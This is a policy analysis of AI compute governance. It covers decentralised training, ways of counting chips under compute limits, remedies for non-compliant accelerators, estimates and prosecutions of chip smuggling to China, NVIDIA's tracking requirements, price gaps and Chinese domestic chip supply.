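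Google's results look better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares training across eight separate groups of chips with conventional training, on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and finds no meaningful difference in test scores. A 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests, against 70.1 per cent with the conventional method. These results may be compatible with the earlier ones, since a 1.5-fold difference in compute can have a small effect on such scores. Kryć, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite evidence that the method becomes more effective as models grow, but none of these studies tested that at the size of a frontier model.

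There was also some doubt about how the method affects later stages of training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) noted that most studies had compared how well models predict text and had seldom tested them after fine-tuning. Google's team has since reported that the method does not harm later training.

For owners of old chips, the most relevant experiment mixed two generations of Google's accelerators. The slowest groups ran 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the researchers added further random delays. The system accepted whichever updates arrived within a short window instead of waiting for the slowest group. A 2-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 55.3 per cent on text and 37.0 per cent on images, compared with 54.4 and 37.6 when all the groups waited. Google concludes that operators can use older generations for extra computing power. The result is encouraging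 but modest, because the model was small and the speed gap was much narrower than the one between an A100 and a B200. The researchers also had to adjust the number of chips in each group because their memory differed.

### How far is this from frontier training?

Training Covenant-72B took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations (6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens). That is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The participants used B200s, so the run did not test old hardware.

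In December 2025, the largest active internet training network that Epoch AI found was training Covenant-72B at an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, equivalent to about 2,300 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak. A leading data centre was about 300 times faster. Epoch AI believes that internet training at frontier scale is technically feasible, but doubts that independent projects can gather enough chips. The largest runs by these projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years at those rates. Comparisons with volunteer computing and Bitcoin suggest that the networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. Epoch AI doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

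The gap is much smaller for a company that owns several large sites and can build its own links. Kryć and colleagues call training across such sites "distributed" and reserve "decentralised" for projects that pool chips from many contributors. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centres. Older chips can also be linked this way. DriveNets (2026), a networking company, says it has joined two clusters of H200s 52 miles apart with a link that carries 111.2 terabits a second with a delay of 0.9 milliseconds. By October, the clusters' operator was selling such a pair to customers as one logical cluster, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*.

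Linking accelerators over long distances still costs money, and Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* explains that even optical links cannot remove the delay. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first. The main reason to spread out is a shortage of power at each location, which applies to old and new chips alike.

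### What exactly does a limit count?

Once several sites can work on one model, a limit on computing power has to specify which chips count together. Suppose an operator has 2,000 H100s: 1,000 at site A, 600 at site B and 400 at site C. A fast private link joins A and B into a single cluster, while C has an ordinary internet connection. The largest customer rents 300 chips at each site. A hypothetical rule sets a limit of 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s.

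| The limit applies to each | Largest group in the fleet | TPP of that group | H100s in groups over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 H100 | 15,824 | 0 |
| Site | 1,000 at A | 15.8 million | 1,000 |
| Cluster | 1,600 at A and B | 25.3 million | 1,600 |
| Customer | 900 at A, B and C | 14.2 million | 900 |
| Owner | 2,000 | 31.6 million | 2,000 |

The five answers differ even though the hardware is the same. (The other customers in this example each rent fewer than 758 chips.) Changing the size of the limit would not make the answers agree. With a limit of 20 million TPP, the operator would comply if officials counted by site or customer, but not by cluster or owner.

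The whole fleet has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 2 per cent of the level at which Executive Order 14110 required companies to report a cluster. But at 40 per cent of peak speed, it could reach the EU's training threshold in about 146 days. The EU counts the total operations in a training run, whether or not the chips are in one building.

Site limits are the easiest to inspect, because an official can visit a building and count what is inside, but they reveal less about a training run that uses several buildings. A cluster limit is closer to how engineers use the chips, but it requires lawmakers to define a cluster. If their only test were the executive order's link speed of 100 gigabits a second, Google's four regions would count as four clusters even though they trained one model. A better definition would also depend on whether the sites were working on the same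 run. The November export rule moves toward this by adding up a restricted company's access across linked data centres.

A customer limit applies to whoever controls the work, so it treats a tenant with 900 chips at one site the same as a tenant with 300 at each of three sites. It depends on accurate customer records, which providers may need to share with each other. For a rule aimed at large training runs, counting both by customer and by run seems best. A site count is still useful as a check on both.

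### Reassignment as a remedy

Reassigning an accelerator can end a restricted use or move the chip to a known location, but it cannot add a missing feature or bring the chip's TPP under a limit. Outside the United States, the reassignment may itself be a transfer that needs a licence.

The simplest remedy is to move the chips to unrestricted work. A new contract and new billing records would support the owner's claim to have done this, but they wouldn't prove what the machines are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that data centres keep a register of how they use their chips. Inspectors would check parts of it, and the operator would then have to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

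A fleet of 2,000 H100s provides 1.44 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for 95 per cent of them as inference for known customers, 72,000 hours remain unexplained. At 40 per cent of peak, the chips could perform about 10²³ operations in that time, so similar gaps would take more than eight years to add up to 10²⁵. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the same 5 per cent would reach 10²⁵ in two months. An inspector can therefore accept rougher records from a small fleet than from a large one, provided that nobody is combining the unexplained hours of many fleets.

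An inspector could test the register by rerunning some of the declared jobs and checking that the results match what the operator recorded. Scher and Thiergart warn that this requires a data centre which both sides trust with the developer's code and data, and say that would be hard to arrange between rival states. It may be easier for a national regulator dealing with a domestic cloud company. Temporary access to the code would also make power readings more useful, because inspectors could learn what pattern of power use each kind of work produces on that equipment. Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers would also help, and neither requires any technology.

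Owners can also move old chips to a monitored site. The inspector would want to check that the same serial numbers leave one inventory and enter the other, and then use the usual cameras or seals. Moving the chips also leaves fewer buildings to watch, which matters because Scher and Thiergart think even relatively small data centres might need monitoring if a government tried to hide a large run.

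A third remedy keeps the chips where they are but divides them into smaller clusters. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only enough bandwidth to the outside for text to go in and out, not for the updates that training requires. They believe this needs only minor modifications to existing technology and no access to the operator's code, so it could suit A100s as well as newer chips.

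Because low-communication training needs so little bandwidth, a regulator would have to set any limit on outside connections far below normal data-centre speeds and review it as the methods improve. In Google's simulation of training across eight data centres, the conventional method needed 198 gigabits a second, while Google's new method needed only 0.84 gigabits. Each Covenant-72B participant managed with an upload speed of 110 megabits a second. Text services could work within a lower limit, since 128 chips writing 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each need about 3.2 megabits a second, but services that produce video might not. Inspectors would need to see and seal the cables and the switches' settings, since an operator could otherwise restore the old connections after the visit.

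Even well-documented inference may not satisfy every rule. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning are also inference, and another site can use them to train a stronger model. An inspector checking a promise to serve only ordinary customers would therefore need to know where the output goes as well as what the chips are running. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, says that thresholds for training compute become less useful if running a model for longer makes it more capable.

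## How does enforcement change what happens to non-compliant chips?

Inspectors have to find the owner of a set of H100s before they can check how the owner uses them. NVIDIA sold most of the older accelerators before it had software for tracking them, and many passed through a server maker and a reseller before reaching an operator. Until regulators work out who holds these chips, enforcement will fall mainly on owners who are easy to find, which will make untraceable chips more attractive to buyers who want to avoid the rules.

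### Rebuilding the record of owners

A regulator could start with the manufacturers and work towards the racks:

1. NVIDIA and the other chip designers hand over the serial numbers they sold, with the name of each buyer.
2. Server makers and resellers report which machine each chip went into and who bought it.
3. Customs records show which of those machines crossed a border.
4. Operators list the chips they have, and inspectors check the serial numbers at a sample of sites.

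Investigators already use parts of this method. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked NVIDIA for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore customer now under investigation.

Requests to five companies would cover most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025. Everyone else owned nearly 6 million of the total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Outsiders know less about where the chips are. By September 2026, Epoch AI's site-by-site survey, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

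Public estimates are too coarse to show which chips are missing. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction to estimates that had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Tracking individual chips by serial number avoids this problem, but only if every intermediary keeps honest records. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, calls for stronger and more consistent checks on intermediaries such as resellers and distributors.

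Customs data can reveal a smuggling route without identifying the chips shipped along it. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Some of those servers may have held no AI chips, and two countries' trade figures rarely match exactly, but differences in record-keeping alone are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.

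Supplier visits provide another check. Bloomberg, quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA accelerators by November 2025. NVIDIA had catalogued Megaspeed servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 accelerators. The other 50,000 or so could have been in storage, at uncatalogued sites or in another country.

If every lawful owner answered truthfully, a rebuilt record would miss only the smuggled chips. Those make up about 3 per cent of the world's computing power on Epoch AI's median estimate, and about 8 per cent at the top of its range. Even 3 per cent is more than six times the computing power of 100,000 H100s, which could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. Small owners and defunct resellers would leave further gaps in the record.

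### How many chips have smugglers diverted?

Epoch AI reached its median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by combining two estimates. For one of them, it listed the public cases from 2024 and 2025 of chips leaving lawful supply chains, which involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered that figure to account for false or exaggerated claims and raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

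A simplified version of the calculation shows which assumptions matter. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89 per cent of the listed computing power. Epoch AI counts between half and all of the alleged Supermicro diversion, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 unexplained chips. The midpoints are about 106,000 and 55,000 H100-equivalents, and the remaining cases add 30,000. If 80 per cent of the reporting is accurate and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is

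(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The simplified total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and about 190,000 at 80 per cent. The detection rate therefore affects the total more than any single case does, and it is also the least certain number. Epoch AI chose it partly by analogy with the detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (about 33 per cent).

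The second estimate starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of vendors in 2024 (between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000). The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with an allowance for those that bypass the vendors.

Other researchers have published similar figures. CNAS estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's market estimate follows the CNAS method, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent.

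The Malaysian customs gap of $3.2 billion is a more independent check. By Epoch AI's figures, the servers in the Supermicro case cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the gap corresponds to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. One route of that size makes a total of several hundred thousand plausible, although the gap may include chips from cases Epoch AI had already counted.

In a March letter, Senator Cotton's office (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, as fearing that the smuggling his department catches is "just the tip of the iceberg".

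### What have the courts established?

The evidence behind these totals ranges from a guilty plea to discrepancies in shipping records.

| Case | Scale | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | $160 million of H100s and H200s | Guilty plea |
| Supermicro servers | About $2.5 billion | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one is a fugitive |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 accelerators unaccounted for | Criminal investigation; no charges announced; company denies wrongdoing |
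| C4ADS trade records | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million | Findings by a private group; no court has tested them |

The Hao Global case is the most firmly established. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu bought chips from a supplier in North Carolina and lied on the shipping documents. Companies and individuals with links to China funded the scheme with more than $50 million in wire transfers. Prosecutors called it the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Agents seized some of the chips and stopped others worth about $100 million from leaving the country. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that, according to the plea deal, probably reached China.

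The Supermicro case is much larger. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the Californian server maker, a sales manager in Taiwan and an outside contractor (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers worth about $2.5 billion, and brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment identifies $510 million worth that went to China, all from April and May 2025. Supermicro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the alleged scheme.

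The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment accuses him of helping to stage dummy servers in December 2025 for a Commerce Department inspection of machines that were already in China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* adds that workers used hair dryers to remove serial-number labels and put them on the dummies. An inspector who reads only the labels could record the missing chips as present. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, pleaded not guilty. Sun's plea doesn't settle the charges against Liaw or the full $2.5 billion.

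Megaspeed's case is at an earlier stage. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and in June 2025 its agents inspected the company with Singapore's police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Business Today notes that the two departments' joint statement announced no charges against the company or the executive.

C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to identify 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. The shipments were worth about 0.5 per cent of the alleged Supermicro diversion. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, so its investigation is better evidence of the routes than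 of the volume.

### What can prosecutions, deadlines and rewards achieve?

Criminal penalties deter people whom a US court can reach. Business Today reports 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. But cases take years, and a conviction doesn't return the chips. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027. A chip diverted in the scheme's first months would be nearly four years old by then, which could be most of its working life.

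Licence deadlines work faster, but only on operators that regulators can identify. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that already serve restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Their applications should also help fill in the missing records, because applicants have to describe their chips and customers. An operator that doesn't apply may avoid attention for some time.

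Whistleblowers could help expose owners who stay silent, since staging dummy servers takes many workers, any of whom might be willing to talk. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed and sent to the House, would pay for such information. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a person whose original information leads to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to open a secure reporting site within 120 days of enactment and investigate credible reports within 60 days. Employers could not lawfully dismiss or harass staff who report violations.

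The reward depends on the government collecting a fine, which is a weakness in the cases that are hardest to detect. The US attorney in the Hao Global case described the company as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". A technician who reported a similar company might receive very little, while someone at a large manufacturer could become rich. Fixed payments for a verified chip location would avoid this difference, but the government would need another way to fund them. US protections against retaliation may also do little to protect a data-centre worker in Malaysia or China.

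### Future supply as leverage

NVIDIA can put pressure on an operator without going to court, because most operators want more chips. It first did this in Southeast Asia, by requiring companies to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners. Partners get NVIDIA's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware, citing press reports, says NVIDIA also removed half of the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers and told cloud providers to keep at least 51 per cent of their computing services with customers outside China.

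On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA extended the software requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the announcement came a day before NVIDIA's chief executive was due to appear before Congress. NVIDIA gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, disclosed no penalties for operators that fail to comply. The main threat therefore appears to be the loss of future orders.

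That threat is serious for a growing company. Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100-equivalents and plans to expand at the worldwide rate of 2.5 times a year. Within twelve months it needs another 15,000 from NVIDIA, which is more than it already owns. Installing a free monitoring program, even on its old chips, is a small burden compared with losing that supply.

An owner that needs no new chips has much less to lose. It could refuse to install Fleet Intelligence and keep running its A100s, because the software cannot stop a chip from working. NVIDIA can withhold technical support, as it says it does for diverted systems, but independent repairers in China already fix A100s and H100s without NVIDIA's help. A shell company that plans to buy once and disappear will not care about its standing with NVIDIA. Other owners can turn to the second-hand market, though a sale in one of the countries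 under the November rule may need a licence.

NVIDIA also has to recognise the buyer. It put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* describes a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months, either from NVIDIA or through third parties. NVIDIA replied that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship to Megaspeed. If the report is right, banning one company by name did little to stop supply to the group.

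The supply of new chips works as an incentive only if operators that comply can reliably keep buying them. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) reports that ten days after the Commerce Department published the November rule, NVIDIA told its partners to halt server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. An honest operator there might then get no new chips whether or not it installed the software.

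### Who pays for uneven enforcement?

Cloud companies that operate openly have to install software, answer auditors and turn away some customers, while smugglers do none of this. If enforcement works this way, chips should become cheaper among visible owners and more expensive in places that US inspectors cannot reach. Prices for servers with eight B300 chips are one way to test this prediction.

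| Date | Price in China | Price quoted in the US | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.59 million) | $0.5 million | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $0.55 million | 1.8 |
| Mid-2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $0.4 million | 2.8 |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $0.77–1.2 million | 2.5–3.9 |

The figures for late 2025 and April come mainly from a Reuters report in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* relays the Financial Times's mid-2026 figures, and Freedom Bunker relays the latest ones from the South China Morning Post. US quotes vary with the supplier and the equipment included, so the ratios are rough. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports a markup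 of five to six times, using a lower US price from the Washington Post's November investigation. The price in yuan is easier to compare over time, and it rose 5.5-fold in about a year.

Enforcement explains part of that rise. Reuters's sources said prices rose sharply after the Supermicro charges in March, when sellers had trouble getting supplies. But they also cited strong demand from Chinese technology companies and uncertainty over H200 exports. The price had already reached about 15 million yuan some months before December, so the November rule can explain only the last part of the increase.

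Rents since that rule are stronger evidence, because they rose in China and fell in the United States. Freedom Bunker cites a reseller who said that B300 rents in China had risen by nearly 10 per cent since mid-November. In the United States, the hourly rent for one B300 fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19. Stronger demand for AI worldwide would normally push rents up in both countries. A Goldman Sachs specialist also reported an unusually large number of used B300 systems for sale, which fits accounts of Southeast Asian operators trying to reduce their exposure to the rule. The rent changes are small and cover only a few weeks, but they are what uneven enforcement would produce.

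There is less evidence about older chips. One Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that he had no B300 servers to sell or rent and that the H200, H100 and A100 were the best alternatives. Thubron reports that the price of a workstation card, the RTX 6000 Pro, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 yuan in the first half of 2026. Buyers who cannot get the best chips seem to be bidding up weaker ones, so an A100 in Shenzhen that a US regulator would call non-compliant is likely to stay in use.

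The wider price gap also makes diversion more tempting for owners elsewhere. In late 2025, an operator who sent 100 B300 servers to China could have gained about $9 million over the US price. In December 2026, the gain would have been roughly $180 million to $220 million, before the smugglers' share and any discount for used machines. Preferred access to new chips has to be worth more than that to deter a dishonest operator, unless the risk of prison is enough.

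Operators who want to leave the market lawfully also need buyers. According to Tom's Hardware, a landlord in Malaysia ended Megaspeed's contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider. That is enough power for about 28,500 B200s at 2.4 kilowatts per chip. Whoever owns a fleet of that size has to move, sell or store it, and regulators can easily lose track of the chips when that happens. The November rule already exempts many sales to companies with US headquarters, so an honest seller in Malaysia has a legal alternative to selling in Shenzhen, where the price is much higher.

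## Do compute rules divide the AI ecosystem, and does the division last?

In early December 2026, an eight-chip B300 server cost at least two and a half times as much in China as in the United States. That price gap reflects a division between operators that inspectors can reach and those they can't. Compute rules can also divide old chips from new ones, one country from another, and users of one software platform from users of its rival. The four divisions overlap. An H20, a weakened chip that NVIDIA designed for China, is an older model that runs NVIDIA's software, and one in Shanghai is also in a restricted country and out of reach of US inspectors. But different causes sustain the divisions, so they won't necessarily end together.

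| Division | What sustains it | What dissolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new chips | Rules that apply only at manufacture or transfer | Growth in new chips; retirement of old ones |
| Monitored and unmonitored operators | Extra money for chips that nobody can trace; gaps in inspection | Repeal of the rule, or inspections that reach nearly everyone |
| Countries | Licence requirements; a protected domestic chip industry | Repeal or easy licences, unless the domestic industry survives them |
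| Software platforms | Code, tools and skills that suit one maker's chips | Portable software, or a rival that is much cheaper or faster |

### When does a temporary rule have lasting effects?

Economists call an outcome path dependent when it depends on the order of past events as well as on present costs and preferences. The standard example is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because most offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because most typists knew the layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argued that this kept QWERTY in use even though a later design, the Dvorak keyboard, let people type faster.

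W. Brian Arthur (1989) put the idea into mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Buyers in his model arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In a version for AI chips, a new developer chooses NVIDIA's platform over Huawei's if

v_N + r × n_N > v_H + r × n_H

Here v is the value of a platform on its own merits, n is the number of developers already using it, and r is the value each of them adds by writing tools and finding bugs. A developer already on Huawei's platform would also have to pay a switching cost, s, and so would move to NVIDIA only if

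v_N − v_H > r × (n_H − n_N) + s

Suppose NVIDIA's platform is better by 30 points, every thousand developers add one point to a platform, and NVIDIA starts with 60,000 developers to Huawei's 10,000. A newcomer gains 80 points by choosing NVIDIA over Huawei. A ban then leaves NVIDIA with 30,000 developers and Huawei with 70,000. When the government lifts the ban, Huawei's lead in developers is worth 40 points, which outweighs NVIDIA's 30-point advantage, so newcomers keep choosing Huawei. If r and s were both zero, everyone would go back to NVIDIA immediately.

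Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys*. The best-known evidence for the Dvorak layout came from a wartime US Navy study that the layout's inventor had apparently run himself, and a government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued that anyone who would gain from a better standard has a reason to pay for the change. This second argument is fairly strong for AI chips, because a few large companies buy most of them and a chipmaker can send engineers to convert a customer's code.

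The formula suggests that a division by chip age should fade. An A100 doesn't become more useful because other people keep theirs, and moving to a newer NVIDIA chip usually takes little new code. At the current growth rate, exempt chips fall below a tenth of the world's computing power in about two and a half years. The division between monitored and unmonitored operators should last about as long as the rule behind it, because nobody would pay extra for an untraceable chip if the same chip were legal. A country that only buys chips can go back to its old suppliers once it no longer needs licences. Countries that have built factories and trained engineers have less reason to go back, as do developers who have rewritten their software, so those changes could outlast both the old chips and the rule.

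### China's stock of chips

China is the best test of these predictions, because the controls on it have lasted four years. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk adds up the compute from every source it could identify, using 8-bit speed to convert chips into H100-equivalents.

| Source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| A100s bought before October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800s and H800s bought over the next year | 237,000 | 155,000 |
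| H20s bought until April 2025 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| AMD chips bought legally | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Smuggled chips | Uncertain | 452,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | About 2.4 million | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | Uncertain | 1,026,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million). The figure for rented chips is the least certain. A colleague independently reached almost the same total by working backwards from the computing power that Chinese models need, though both estimates could be well off.

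About 1.8 million H100-equivalents are in China, not counting rented chips. The A100s bought before the first controls supply only 3 per cent of that total. All the chips bought legally from NVIDIA and AMD, including those restricted later, supply about a quarter. The division between old and new chips is therefore fading in China too, although the country can't buy the newest chips.

### How large is the domestic supply?

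Chinese companies have replaced much of what NVIDIA used to sell. Suppliers shipped 2.008 million AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to data from the research firm IDC in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, a Reuters report in The Standard. NVIDIA shipped 678,000 of them, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, which gave it 34 per cent of the market. Tom's Hardware put its 2025 share at just under 60 per cent. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and four other Chinese companies together had 19 per cent of the market. In July, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put the domestic share above half but found NVIDIA still ahead in training the most advanced models.

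IDC's figures count chips, and Chinese chips are weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while NVIDIA will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. In computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA's. The strongest version of Huawei's new Ascend 950 has about half the H100's 8-bit speed and similar memory bandwidth. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips into one system, but Epoch AI estimates that its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

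Some of this domestic supply also relies on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor silicon made by TSMC in Taiwan. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use foreign memory, from old stockpiles or smugglers. Huawei will probably use up its stockpiles this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's through 2028.

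The industry could still outlast the controls. Once a factory is paid for, its owner will keep it running as long as sales cover its running costs, much as the owner of an old A100 does. Huawei also has money to invest. It expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

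### Are Chinese developers leaving CUDA?

CUDA is the software that lets programmers use NVIDIA's chips for general calculations. It includes a compiler and large libraries of fast routines. Most AI researchers use it indirectly, through an open-source framework called PyTorch. Huawei's counterpart is called CANN. A trained model is mostly a file of numbers, so it can run on either company's chips, and ordinary PyTorch code may need few changes. Most of the effort in switching chips goes into rewriting kernels, which are short programs tuned to one chip's memory and arithmetic units, and finding out why a long training run crashes on the new hardware.

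These difficulties held back DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company still served most of its users on Western hardware. Epoch AI describes the software around Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

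More recent accounts suggest that leaving CUDA has become easier, but they come mostly from Huawei. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, relaying The Register, reports a claim by Huawei's chip-design arm that leading AI laboratories find CUDA less important than they did two years ago. The arm says new model designs have made developers rely less on CUDA's special features. DeepSeek has now used Huawei chips for more than a year and has released tools to help others do the same. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips outsell NVIDIA's in China. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 don't support that, though Huawei may have overtaken NVIDIA since. None of these accounts shows how many developers have stopped using CUDA.

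Tools that make code portable can also weaken lock-in. If a developer can move from CUDA to CANN in a month, moving back may not take much longer. CUDA also benefits from work done outside China. A Chinese team can use a library that someone in Toronto wrote for NVIDIA chips, so losing some Chinese users removes only a small part of CUDA's advantage.

Lock-in is more likely in some kinds of work than in others. Epoch AI compares NVIDIA's B300, at about $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for which it assumes a price of $20,000. The B300 does 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second and the Huawei chip does 2 quadrillion. If a company could buy B300s freely, $100 million would pay for 2,500 of them. Matching their peak speed would take about 16,900 Huawei chips, costing about $338 million. Switching costs would have to exceed the difference, about $240 million, to keep that company on Huawei's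 platform.

The result is very different for work limited by memory bandwidth, such as writing a chatbot's replies. The B300 has twice the Huawei chip's bandwidth but also costs twice as much, so any switching cost could keep a customer with Huawei. The calculation leaves out electricity, networking and software efficiency, which would probably favour NVIDIA. Still, inference seems more likely than training to stay on Chinese chips if controls end.

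For now, scarcity matters more than lock-in. In December, a B300 server in China cost about $3 million, or about $375,000 per chip. At that price, Huawei's chip does nearly three times as many operations per dollar, so a company may buy it because the B300, though better, is too expensive.

### Why 600,000 NVIDIA chips are waiting in Hong Kong

The H200 sales of 2026 gave some idea of what happens when the United States relaxes its controls. President Trump said in December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that the United States approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. US conditions included a 25 per cent tariff on H200s imported into the United States on their way to China, and a cap on total shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity NVIDIA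 shipped to US customers.

Beijing then imposed its own limits. By August it was issuing import licences case by case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's US licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, says that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference.

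NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and other licensed chips of that generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, it said it had stopped shipping them, but didn't publicly explain why. Stopping shipments doesn't bring back the chips already in Hong Kong. Morrison Foerster notes that US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Moving those chips to the mainland may therefore not need another US licence unless the end user or end use changes.

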